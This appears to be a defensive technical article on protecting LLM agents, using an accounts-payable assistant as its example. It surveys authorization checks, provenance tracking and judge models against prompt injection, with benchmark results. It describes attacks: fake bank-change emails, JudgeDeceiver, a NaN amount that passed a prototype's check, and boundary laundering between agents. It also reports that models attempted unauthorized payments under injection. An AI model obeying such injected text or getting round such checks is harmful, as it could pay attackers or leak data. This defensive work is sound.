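An invoice for £5,400 is 1.25 standard deviations above the average, so it passes. If the supplier should have charged £4,900, it can overcharge by up to £1,200 per invoice without triggering the check, or £14,400 over 12 monthly invoices. If the application includes each paid invoice when it recalculates the average, the threshold will also rise as the supplier overcharges.

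Lowering the threshold to £5,300 would catch this invoice, but would also hold genuine ones in expensive months. To check whether an amount is correct, the company needs a record of what it received, such as a meter reading or signed timesheets. Without one, software can only flag unusual amounts.

### Asking a second model to judge

There is no simple way to check whether an email is fraudulent. That depends on who sent it and why, which no record shows when the email arrives. The developer can check related facts, such as whether the bank account matches the one on file, but a mismatch may be an honest change of bank, and a match doesn't rule out a false invoice.

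A second LLM can judge questions that ordinary software can't handle. For example, it could flag an invoice that describes an emergency repair when the order was for routine maintenance. It will do better if the developer asks a narrow question and supplies relevant evidence than if they just ask whether something seems wrong.

One résumé detector by Zhang and colleagues first uses a rule-based program to find text that is too small or too pale for a person to see. GPT-5 then classifies each hidden passage as a deliberate attempt at manipulation or an accident of formatting. Only about 2% of résumés reach GPT-5, and the researchers estimate that screening 200,000 résumés would cost about $20 in total.

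An estimated 86.1% of the résumés this detector flags are real cases, based on manual checks. All 100 sampled résumés that a second detector also flagged were real cases, compared with 60 of the 100 sampled that it did not flag. Most of the errors came from harmless design elements, such as watermarks and decorative text.

The number of missed cases is much less certain. The researchers examined 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had cleared and found no hidden injections. That result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, or more than 1,800 résumés, compared with the 878 that the two detectors together had flagged.

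An attacker can also target the judge, since it usually reads text that the attacker wrote. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called JudgeDeceiver that optimises injected text to control a judge's decision. Three detection methods missed between 40% and 100% of these attacks. The survey also describes "master keys", superficial inputs that win a judge's approval without any real reasoning. If the judge and the assistant are the same model, many of the same emails will probably fool both.

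The company can reduce this exposure by giving the judge only the proposed payment and the company's own records. The judge can't read the persuasive parts of the email, but it also loses any clues in the wording. The company would also have to leave out the assistant's note, which could carry the attacker's text to the judge.

The effect of a mistake depends on what the judge's answer can change. If the judge can only hold payments that have passed every other check, an attacker who causes a wrong approval gets no further than they would without a judge. But if the judge's approval can override a failed account match, that wrong approval can get the new account paid.

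## Deciding whether each action is permitted

A payment can match what the company owes, and so pass every semantic check, but still be unauthorized. Suppose the accounts assistant proposes to pay a supplier's genuine £4,900 invoice, for the exact amount and to the account on file. The employee who gave the assistant the task may only be allowed to approve payments up to £2,000, or the finance director may have frozen payments until the end of the month. Authorization depends on who is asking and what the company lets that person do.

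The assistant can exceed the employee's authority because it pays with its own credentials, which makes it a potential confused deputy. Quarkslab, a security company, demonstrated the problem with a small medical assistant. Its tool took a patient number and returned that patient's history. A tester logged in as patient 1 asked for another patient's records and got them. Adding a line to the system prompt that limited the model to the logged-in patient stopped that request, but an injection hidden in an HTML file still retrieved patient 2's records. The patient numbers were all valid, but the tool never checked whether they belonged to the logged-in user.

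### Which tools and which calls

Capability gating sets in advance which tools a model may call. Per-call authorization checks, before each call runs, whether this user may make it with these argument values. A developer who gives the accounts assistant a payment tool but no tool for deleting suppliers has gated its capabilities. That doesn't help with the bank-change email, because paying the supplier and paying a stranger use the same tool.

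Capability gating is still worth doing. It follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access it needs. An assistant that only summarises supplier mail should have no payment credentials. The principle is harder to apply to general-purpose agents. An O'Reilly article describes a coding agent that summarises a file, runs code and queries company data in one session. The article proposes attaching privileges to actions instead of agents. The agent then holds no dangerous credentials, and a program grants it narrow access for one permitted action at a time. In the accounts department, the payment software would keep the credentials and use them only for payments that pass the check.

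### What common frameworks check by default

For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three popular agent-building toolkits in June 2026. By default, all three gated access to tools, but none compared argument values with a policy that fails closed, meaning that it denies a call whenever a check fails or can't finish.

- LangChain and its companion LangGraph looked up the tool that the model had named, usually checked the types of the arguments, and ran it.
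- LlamaIndex checked that the tool existed and ran it with the model's arguments.
- The Stripe Agent Toolkit, from the payments company Stripe, let developers choose the permitted actions and restrict the access key. Within those limits, it passed on whatever amount, customer or other payment details the model supplied.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output requesting that a merchant's payout account be changed to an attacker's. LangChain's normal process made the change in a simulated payment system, and a companion test on LlamaIndex found the same gap. The audit treats these defaults as documented design choices that leave authorization to the application developer, not as vulnerabilities. That seems fair, since a framework's maintainers can't know which accounts a company pays. They could, however, have the framework block payment tools until the application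 developer supplies an authorization rule.

The missing check matters more with cheaper models. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorized action 60% of the time on average and 15 flagship models 19% of the time, though both groups had exceptions. The attacks presented the action as a necessary part of the user's task, much as the bank-change email does. Mistral-large attempted the action in 46% of these trials, but in only 3% of trials with a cruder injection.

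The defaults had changed only partly by November 2026. LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes a component that pauses chosen tool calls for a person's approval. Developers can now make the pause depend on argument values, such as an unfamiliar account. But they still have to add the component, and any tool they don't list runs without review.

The LlamaIndex finding applies to version 0.14.23. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a remote server for agents, which the audit didn't cover. The server requires human confirmation to send money, move it between balances, convert currency or create a refund. The documentation doesn't list this requirement for adding a recipient, so the person confirming a transfer may be the first to see the new recipient's account. Stripe also advises users to turn on tool approval in their client software. From December 2026, the server will no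 longer accept keys with full access to a Stripe account.

### Running a payment through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools. It checks each proposed call in this order and denies the call at the first failure:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Each restricted argument must have a value from its permitted list.
3. For payments and refunds, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
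4. If the tool needs protection against repeats, the application must supply an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment system recognise a second attempt at the same payment.
5. ScopeGate allows the call only if all these checks pass, and it treats any error as a denial.

Suppose the accounts department's policy lists the payment tool, permits the accounts in the supplier file and sets a ceiling of £10,000:

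| Proposed call | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Delete a supplier | Denied: the policy doesn't list the tool |
| Pay £4,900 to the account in the bank-change email | Denied: the account isn't on the permitted list |
| Pay £12,000 to an account on file | Denied: the amount is above the ceiling |
| Pay £4,900 to an account on file, without an idempotency key | Denied: nothing protects against a repeat |
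| Pay £4,900 to an account on file, with a key | Allowed |
| Pay a dishonest £5,400 bill to an account on file, with a key | Allowed |

ScopeGate never reads the bank-change email, so how persuasive the email is does not affect ScopeGate's decision. But ScopeGate checks each argument separately, so it would allow one supplier's invoice to be paid into another supplier's account. Catching that requires the semantic check that compares the account with the invoiced supplier's record.

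None of a fixed set of 48 attempts to get past ScopeGate succeeded. They included altered account names, wrong data types and strange amounts. One had worked on an earlier prototype, which checked only whether the amount exceeded the ceiling. That attempt used the special value "not a number" as the amount. Checking whether this value is greater than any number returns false, so the prototype accepted it. ScopeGate now rejects any amount it can't confirm is within range. The score of 0 out of 48 therefore comes from a test that Mellafe Zuvic had already used to fix the program.

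In an adaptive test, an attacking model received the reason for each denial and tried again, for 40 rounds. ScopeGate denied all 29 of the model's unauthorized calls. The other rounds produced nine malformed calls and two permitted ones. Mellafe Zuvic also simulated a payment agent that read a plausible finance update, similar to the bank-change email. The two models tested proposed the unauthorized payment in all ten trials, and ScopeGate denied it each time. ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls from the same models.

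These are small tests, and one person wrote the program, the policies and the attacks. A control that wrongly denied a quarter of harmless calls would still have about a 6% chance of allowing ten in a row. The adaptive result is easier to believe than a similar score for a classifier, because rewording an attack can't add an account to a list. A longer attack would mainly be a search for programming errors. The tests don't measure whether a real company could write a policy that permits the right payments.

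### Identity and policy from outside the model

Quarkslab fixed its medical assistant by making the tool compare the requested patient number with the user's identity in the login session. A shorter version of the fix removes the patient number from the tool's arguments and has the software take it from the session.

The accounts department could do the same with the bank account. The payment tool would take only a purchase order number and an amount, and the payment software would look up the supplier's account. The model would then have no field in which to enter the attacker's account number.

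The application can't rely on the model's output to identify the user. An email may claim to come from the finance director, and the model may copy that claim into a tool-call argument. Only the login session, which an email can't change, gives reliable evidence of the user's identity.

The policy also has to come from outside the model, so that an email can't change it. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from model output, even indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed for the whole conversation.

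### Limits on a sequence of calls

ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each call separately. Twenty payments of £9,000 would all pass a £10,000 ceiling if each had its own idempotency key. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language whose rules can also depend on earlier calls.

In the main example for Agenra, an agent must remove the private fields from a report, look up Alice's address and send her the result once. Agenra checks that the text came from the tool that removes private fields, that the address matches the one in the company directory, and that the agent hasn't already tried to send it. An address in an email can't replace the one from the directory. If a second lookup returns a different address, Agenra blocks the agent from sending to either address for the rest of the task.

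Each attempt counts toward the limit before the tool runs, even if it then fails. This makes sense for payments because, if the bank's system times out, the application may not know whether the money went out, and a second attempt could pay the supplier twice. Each call must also be permitted by two lists, one for the user and one for the application. An employee who is allowed two payments can therefore make only one through an application limited to one.

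Limits on how many times a permission can be used make a policy harder to change safely, because a change that looks harmless and more permissive can block a legitimate action as well as allow a wrong one. Suppose a task may pay supplier A once and supplier B once. The policy lists a single-use permission to pay B, then one to pay A, and Agenra uses the first permission that fits. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either supplier. If the assistant pays A first, it uses up the widened permission, so it can no longer pay B but can pay A a second time.

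Agenra includes a program that checks whether existing workflows will still work after a policy change. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 changes to test it. The program approved all 21 that preserved every workflow and none of the 30 that broke at least one. Approval doesn't mean the new policy is safe. Raising the limit on sending the report from one to two preserves every workflow, but also lets the agent send it twice.

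The researchers also tested agents that handled the report while under attack. Without a guard, an agent based on Qwen sent the private report in 15 of 20 runs, and one based on Hermes did so in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both counts to zero, but so did a simple guard that the researchers wrote by hand, so Agenra's checks of policy changes are a stronger reason to use it. With or without a guard, Qwen completed the real task in only 5 of the 20 attacked runs and Hermes in 10, so blocking the harmful call didn't get the agents back to their work. In separate trials on GitHub tasks with newer Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials couldn't show a benefit.

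### When the policy has no rule for a call

Agenra denies any call that its policy doesn't cover. This is safe, but it also blocks legitimate steps the developer didn't foresee, such as searching an archive for a missing invoice. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses an LLM judge to fill such policy gaps.

Before the task starts, an LLM that sees only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions writes a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, the values or sources allowed for its sensitive arguments, and the number of uses allowed. An ordinary program then checks every tool call against the list. If the list lacks a permission the agent needs, a separate LLM judge reviews the proposed call and can grant the permission for this task. The program checks the call again before it runs.

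Li and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B on a benchmark that plants attacks in tool results and in the agent's memory:

| Configuration | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Judge calls per task | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Judge reviews every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
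| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| ToolFence without argument checks | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |
| ToolFence without the judge | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |

Removing the deterministic checks on argument values raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%, so these checks accounted for nearly half of the reduction in attack success. The judge mainly helped the agent finish its work and hardly raised the attack success rate on this benchmark. Having the judge review every call took twice as long as ToolFence and gave slightly worse results.

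On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to zero, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. It was much less effective on AgentLAB, where it reduced attack success from 76.3% to 29.4% with the same model. AgentLAB's attacks spread their instructions over several records until the harmful action looks like a necessary step. Li and colleagues say such attacks can lead the judge to approve permissions that are too broad.

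The O'Reilly article argues against using a second LLM for authorization at all, because an attacker can fool it the same way as the first. The AgentLAB result supports that concern, though the judge was GPT-4.1-mini, and a stronger model might do better. The right choice probably depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A judge could reasonably let the accounts assistant search old invoices. If the policy has no rule for a payment, the application should hold it for a clerk.

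ToolFence can also allow a payment to an attacker when the user's request contains the attacker's account number, and a better judge wouldn't fix this. On a set of banking calls, checking permission by tool name alone let through 89% of the unauthorized ones, while the full checks let through 6%. Li and colleagues had added many calls that came at the wrong stage or repeated a completed action, so the improvement partly reflects how they built the set. All five calls that still got through came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord" and ToolFence treated it as the user's choice. The accounts assistant would make the same mistake if an employee believed the bank-change email and typed the new number into their request.

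### What a human approver needs to see

Many companies will want a person to approve some payments. In the O'Reilly article's sample policy, software rejects any invoice above $50,000 and sends other invoices above $10,000 to a person. The £4,900 payment in the bank-change email would fall below both limits. The accounts department should therefore require a person's approval whenever the recipient's account differs from the one on file, whatever the amount.

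Approval requests stop working as a safeguard when they are too frequent. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, and that frequent prompts lead to fatigue. A clerk who has to approve every routine invoice will soon do it without reading. If only unusual payments need approval, the clerk is more likely to notice a changed account.

The approval screen also has to show the details that could be wrong. One sample in LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware* displays the tool's name and all its arguments. Another asks for approval to send an email but shows only the recipient and the subject, so the approver couldn't see confidential data in the body.

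To review a payment, the clerk needs to see the supplier's name, the amount, the purchase order, and the proposed account beside the one on file. The application should take the stored details directly from the company's records, because a summary by the model could repeat the attacker's claims. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* describes a system that shows a reviewer each refund request and the agent's rationale. The rationale may help the reviewer assess a legitimate request, but like the note field, it could contain an attacker's false claims. The screen should at least mark it as unverified.

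An approval should cover one exact call. In Agenra, each approval applies to one tool with specific values, and the agent can use it only once. If the assistant changes the amount after the clerk approves the call, it needs a new approval.

LangChain warns of two ways the approval process can go wrong. First, when the agent resumes, LangChain rechecks the rule that paused it. If the rule no longer calls for a pause, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, if the rule pauses payments to accounts that aren't on file, and a colleague adds the new account while the clerk is checking it, the payment would go out despite the clerk's rejection. Second, if a reviewer sends several decisions together and one is invalid, some approved calls can run while the screen still lists them as waiting. Approving them again runs them twice. An idempotency key would prevent a duplicate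 payment.

### Running the call that passed the check

The program that checks a tool call and the program that runs it can parse the same text as two different calls. A human approver may also approve a different call from the one that runs, because the screen shows only one program's reading of the text. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) proposes parsing each call only once. The application parses the model's text into named values, drops any field that isn't in the approved schema, and passes the result to the checker. If the checker allows the call, the tool receives those same values, not the original text.

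The researchers tested this method with 7,412 inputs designed to make the checker and executor disagree. Without a defence, 361 inputs ran the attacker's action in one pairing of the two programs. Validating the text against the schema first only reduced that number to 352. When the checker parsed the text once but passed the original text to the executor, all 361 still worked. Parsing once and passing on the parsed call stopped every input in all six pairings tested, and blocked none of 1,120 harmless calls. The method also had to drop unapproved fields, because 48 inputs worked on one executor without that step.

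If the checker and the payment software run on different computers, the checker has to send the approved call as text, and the payment software has to parse it again. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz have the checker write the approved values in a standard form that can be parsed in only one way. The checker also adds a cryptographic seal that covers the values and the call's identifier, and the payment software verifies the seal before it reads them. Someone could still copy a sealed call and send it again, so the payment software has to record which calls it has already used. The company should also log the call as it ran, since a log of how the checker read it could hide an attack.

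### Missing rules, exceptions and permitted harm

A program can enforce only the rules somebody has written. The first version of Agenra's report policy didn't require the message text to come from the tool that removes private fields. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from their agent tests, that policy allowed five calls that their hand-written guard rejected. They added the missing rule, and Agenra then rejected all five. The corrected policy still doesn't require the tool's input to be the intended report.

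A rule can also go out of date. The O'Reilly article describes a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce in which researchers got an agent to send customer data to a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations. The domain's registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. An old entry in a supplier file could cause similar trouble if the supplier has closed and somebody else now controls its account. The company therefore needs to review its list of permitted accounts as well as check payments against it.

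When a supplier legitimately changes its bank account, the policy will deny the first payment to the new account just as it denies the fraudulent one. It is better to change the supplier's record through a separate process than to let a clerk override the rule for that payment, because the clerk would face the same decision on the next invoice. In the separate process, one employee phones the supplier on a number already on file, a second employee approves the change, and neither uses the assistant to make it. ScopeGate requires the policy to stay fixed during a conversation, so the assistant would pay the new account only in a later session. The supplier may have to wait a few days for payment.

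Some harmful payments comply with every rule, as the dishonest £5,400 bill does. An attacker might also persuade the assistant to pay genuine invoices weeks early, which could leave the company short of cash.

Authorization can still limit the damage. With a £10,000 ceiling per payment and a quota of 20 payments a day, an attacker who completely controls the assistant's output can make it pay out at most £200,000 a day, and only to suppliers on file. The company can lower that figure by tightening either limit, but it will then hold more genuine payments for a clerk.

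## Controlling which sources can influence an action

A list of permitted accounts, like the one in ScopeGate's policy, works because a company knows in advance whom it pays. Many arguments can't be checked this way. An assistant that books hotels or answers mail has to accept names and addresses that were not listed in advance, and even the accounts assistant has to handle a new amount on most invoices. A developer can still control such a value by its provenance, the record of which source it came from. For example, a provenance rule can let an email supply an order number but not a bank account number, even though both are well-formed strings of digits.

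### One model reads, another acts

The simplest rule is to keep untrusted text, such as emails, away from the model that has the tools. Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model sees the user's request and calls the tools, but never reads the emails. A quarantined model reads the emails and has no tools. When the quarantined model writes a summary, an ordinary program stores it under a name. The privileged model can use that name to show the user the summary, but it never sees the text. An injection in an email can still corrupt the summary, but it can't trigger a tool call.

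*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) points out that the privileged model then can't make decisions that depend on the text's content. For example, it could forward an email but couldn't tell an invoice from a holiday notice.

Their remedy, first published in September 2025, lets the quarantined model answer the privileged one only with whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, or choices from a list that the developer wrote. The model provider's structured output feature enforces these types. The researchers also cap the length of lists, since a long enough series of permitted values could spell out a hidden message.

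Placing a schema between the model that reads untrusted text and the model with the tools is a stronger use of structured output than placing one on the final answer. The attacker's sentences never reach the model with the tools, so nobody has to recognise them as an attack. A schema on the final answer applies only after that model has read the attacker's text.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents with and without this separation:

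| Task and model | What the reading model passes on | Attack success | Tasks completed with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings, GPT-4o | Time slots from a fixed list | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | Bug category, file numbers and line numbers | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

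In the shopping task, the attacker added an instruction to one review of the product the user wanted. The defended agent saw only the median scores for support and relevance, plus the number of reviews. In the scheduling task, the other party asked by email for the contents of the user's calendar. The defended agent saw only the times the other party had proposed. Neither agent needed the prose in the reviews or emails, so removing it caused no measurable loss.

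The bug-fixing agent did need the text of the bug report, and Jacob and colleagues tried to make up for its loss. A planning model with no access to the report explored the suspect code and wrote three repair plans. A quarantined judge with access to the report then selected a plan by number. The plans could be free text because no untrusted text had gone into them. The share of bugs fixed still fell by 23 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to the natural-language context in real bug reports. The same problem will arise whenever a task depends on the wording of untrusted text, as when an agent answers a complaint or applies a contract's payment terms.

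Narrow types also don't guarantee that the values are true. Jacob and colleagues say that an attacker could still mislead the quarantined model into passing on irrelevant or false information, which they exclude from their definition of prompt injection. This is a large exception for the accounts assistant, because a bank account number is an integer. If the developer lets the reading model pass on account numbers as integers, the attacker can get their own number through without including any instruction.

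### How CaMeL tracks the source of each value

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before anyone opens an email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The restricted language leaves out constructs such as open-ended loops.
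3. When the program needs something from an email, the interpreter asks the quarantined model to extract it and stores the answer in a variable. The privileged model doesn't see the answer.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. It also tracks which values each new value depends on, so copying or reformatting a value doesn't remove its origin.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels. The policy allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

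Suppose an employee asks the accounts assistant to pay the invoice for order 1182. The privileged model might write a program that finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and calls the payment tool. When the bank-change email arrives, the program passes the attacker's account number to the payment tool, but the number keeps the email's label. A policy that accepts account numbers only from the supplier file will deny the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a model extracts a recipient's address from an email and the address stays untrusted when it reaches the "to" field.

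CaMeL automatically prevents emails from adding steps to the program, because the privileged model fixed the program in advance. It does not automatically prevent them from influencing which of the existing steps run. For example, if the program pays urgent invoices today and others on their due date, a supplier can get paid today by writing "urgent" in an email.

The second protection, control over the values, depends on the policies. Without a policy on the payment tool, the program above would pay the attacker. A sample rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. An accounts department couldn't use this rule as written, because its payment amounts come from invoices written by suppliers. It would need one rule for the account and a looser one for the amount, such as requiring the amount to match the purchase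 order.

CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a plan that lacks a required approval may do a lot of work before it fails. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program before any tool runs. If some path through the program breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and tries again. The analysis simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

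### When one agent passes text to another

Some companies divide work among several agents, and CaMeL's protection can fail at the point where one agent instructs another. For *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2 with no policies. They asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. The database contained an injected request to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

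The coordinator and the database agent behaved correctly, and the injection didn't change either of their programs. But the coordinator put the summary into a sentence telling the notification agent what to send. The notification agent treated that sentence as its user's request, so its privileged model read the injected text as a trusted instruction and wrote a program that also sent the email. The researchers call this boundary laundering. An accounts department would be exposed to it if one agent read the mail and told a payment agent in plain language what to pay.

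The fix splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their labels when they pass between agents. On an adapted version of AgentDojo with five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and zero with the fix. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering.

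### CapLite: fixing the actions before reading

CaMeL needs a model that can write a working program, and small models often can't. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. With one model, 68% of runs produced no runnable program.

The researchers also tested three defences in which the agent's own model writes the rules that code then enforces. In one of them, Progent, the model writes a policy of permitted calls. These policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models and blocked 25% to 77% of the changes the agents tried to make under attack. An LLM also generates ToolFence's permission list, so the list's quality will depend on the model too.

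CapLite, published in November 2026, takes authorization away from the model. Fixed rules sort the tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions. "Get" and "search" only read, while "send", "pay" and "delete" change something, so CapLite treats them as writes. It denies any tool that it can't classify. Other rules pick out the sensitive arguments, which decide whom or what a call affects: recipients, accounts, amounts, record identifiers and web addresses. A task then runs in four steps:

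1. The model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and lists the calls it expects to need. It leaves placeholders for values it doesn't know yet. The list of writes is now final.
2. The model reads emails and other material with read-only tools.
3. Code extracts possible values from that material. For a sensitive argument, it keeps only the values that also appear in the user's request. The model fills each placeholder by choosing one of the candidates, or answers "none" or "ask".
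4. Before each write, code checks that every sensitive argument exactly equals a value in the request or one that the user has confirmed. A request that mentions 100 doesn't permit an amount of 1.

An injection therefore can't add a write, or direct one to a recipient or account that the user neither stated nor confirmed. Both protections are necessary. In tests on eight of the models, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when the researchers let the model add writes after reading, and 106 succeeded when they removed the check on arguments.

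The guarantee doesn't stop injected text from affecting dates, the wording of a message, what else the agent reads or the final answer to the user. AgentDojo includes an attack that only asks for a particular sentence in the final answer. Xu and colleagues say CapLite doesn't defend against this attack, and they left it out of their attack success rate. Like ToolFence, CapLite accepts an attacker's account number if the user types it into the request.

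Across all 15 models, the results on AgentDojo were:

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

Averaged across models, CapLite matched CaMeL with less than a fifth of the tokens, but both defences halved the ordinary work the agents finished. Most of CapLite's failures came from poor plans or wrong answers, and only 8 to 12% came from requests for confirmation. But on Gemma-4-12B, which usually writes valid programs, CaMeL completed 55.5% of attacked tasks and CapLite 42.0%. A CaMeL program can loop through records and react to their contents, which a fixed list of calls can't do.

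Xu and colleagues considered relaxing the rule for identifiers so that, when a user asks for a file by name, CapLite could accept the identifier of any record with that name. They rejected this change after an attack that planted a record with the right name succeeded in 23 of 103 attempts. A record's name describes its contents but doesn't identify who created it, which is what the agent needs to check.

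CapLite would suit the accounts assistant if employees gave the amount and order number in their requests, such as "pay £4,900 against order 1182". A request to deal with the morning's invoices contains neither, so CapLite would have to ask the clerk to confirm every payment, and the clerk would soon do so without reading the details.

### Support and authority are separate tests

CapLite accepts a sensitive value only from the user. This is too strict when the user expects the agent to look up the value, such as the amount to pay on a bill. AuthorityFlow, the defence that Wang and colleagues developed alongside FactAuthBench, specifies for each task which source may determine each value.

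AuthorityFlow splits each tool result into stretches of text with a single origin. In a bank transaction, for example, the bank maintains the account field and the sender writes the note. Each stretch gets a base trust level of high, low or unknown, and a claim of official status within the text doesn't raise that level. AuthorityFlow then uses the request and the tool descriptions to determine which stretches may establish which facts. It freezes these permissions before it examines any value the agent proposes.

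When the agent proposes a call, an auxiliary LLM traces each important argument back to the facts it depends on and the evidence for them. Write *S*(*E*, *f*) = 1 if the evidence *E* supports the fact *f*, and *A*(*r*, *f*) = 1 if source *r* may determine *f* in this task. AuthorityFlow accepts the fact only if:

*S*(*E*, *f*) = 1, and *A*(*r*, *f*) = 1 for every source *r* in *E*

The call runs only if every fact behind every important argument passes.

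The bank-change email passes the first test because it states that the supplier's account is the new one. It fails the second because an email isn't allowed to determine an account. ScopeGate would let through a payment to an account that the assistant took from another supplier's record. That record passes the second test because it is allowed to determine accounts, but it fails the first because it doesn't support using that account for this invoice.

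Wang and colleagues tested AuthorityFlow on Qwen3.6-27B with parts of it removed. Removing the authority test raised the attack success rate from 9.03% to 62.50%, and removing the support test raised it to 28.47%. Giving each source one fixed trust level for all tasks hardly changed security, but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 82.64% to 59.72%. A fixed level blocks many legitimate uses because the same source can be right for one value and wrong for another.

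AuthorityFlow gives no guarantee like CaMeL's or CapLite's, because an LLM makes the judgements. When GPT-4o replaced Qwen3.6-27B as the auxiliary model, the attack success rate was 15.28%, and with Llama-3.3-70B it was 24.31%. The auxiliary model also has to read the attacker's text to trace the evidence. Wang and colleagues leave its robustness to adversarial reasoning to future work.

### Repetition is not evidence

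A value can seem better supported each time it appears. The bank-change email gives a new account, a follow-up email repeats it, and a later search of the mailbox returns both. An agent might count these as three pieces of evidence, although the same attacker wrote both emails.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SARA, a defence that limits how text in tool results can influence later calls. A separate LLM reads each tool result without seeing the user's task and judges whether the text proposes an action. If it does, SARA records the proposed tool and argument values. After that, any call with real effects needs support from the user's request or from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded. If an argument value first appeared as part of a proposal in untrusted text, its later appearances in the history don't count as support, though the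 user can still authorize the value directly.

With GPT-4o-mini, removing the rule raised the attack success rate from 0.06% to 0.65% on AgentDojo and from 0.17% to 0.75% on AgentDyn. The effect is small because few attacks depend on repetition. Using the history at all matters much more for completing tasks. When SARA no longer counted earlier successful calls as support, the share of attacked tasks completed fell by about 10 percentage points on AgentDojo and 13 on AgentDyn, because agents often need a file number or booking reference that they can only get from an earlier call.

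SARA lets calls run without the full review until a tool result appears to propose an action, which leaves a gap that matters for payments. The bank-change email would probably trigger the review because it requests payments to a new account, but an invoice that only lists the attacker's account under "bank details" might not. Guo and colleagues treat attacks that work purely through data as outside SARA's scope, and they describe SARA as a runtime mechanism without a formal guarantee. AuthorityFlow doesn't depend on phrasing in the same way, because it checks where the account came from even if nothing looked like a command.

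### Security against finished work

On FactAuthBench with Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.06% | 90.28% | 3.47% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.69% | 43.75% | 29.17% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 82.64% | 27.08% |
| AuthorityFlow with repair | 9.03% | 84.72% | 58.33% |

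In the last row, an added step proposes a corrected argument after AuthorityFlow blocks a call, and the correction must pass the same tests. One of 144 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and 13 succeeded against AuthorityFlow. CaMeL completed 63 of 144 ordinary tasks, and AuthorityFlow completed 119.

Which is better depends on how common attacks are and what they cost. Suppose a clerk can finish a failed task for £5, and a successful attack costs £4,900. CaMeL prevents 8.33 more successful attacks per 100 attacked tasks than AuthorityFlow, and leaves 38.89 more ordinary tasks per 100 for the clerk. If *a* is the share of tasks that an attacker targets, the two designs cost the same when:

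*a* × 0.0833 × £4,900 = (1 − *a*) × 0.3889 × £5

This gives *a* = 0.47%, or one task in 211. AuthorityFlow is cheaper if attacks are rarer than this. The calculation leaves out the clerk's work on attacked tasks, which the two designs completed at similar rates without the repair step. The estimate probably overstates AuthorityFlow's advantage, because an attacker who finds a text that causes an error in AuthorityFlow's auxiliary model can send the same text again.

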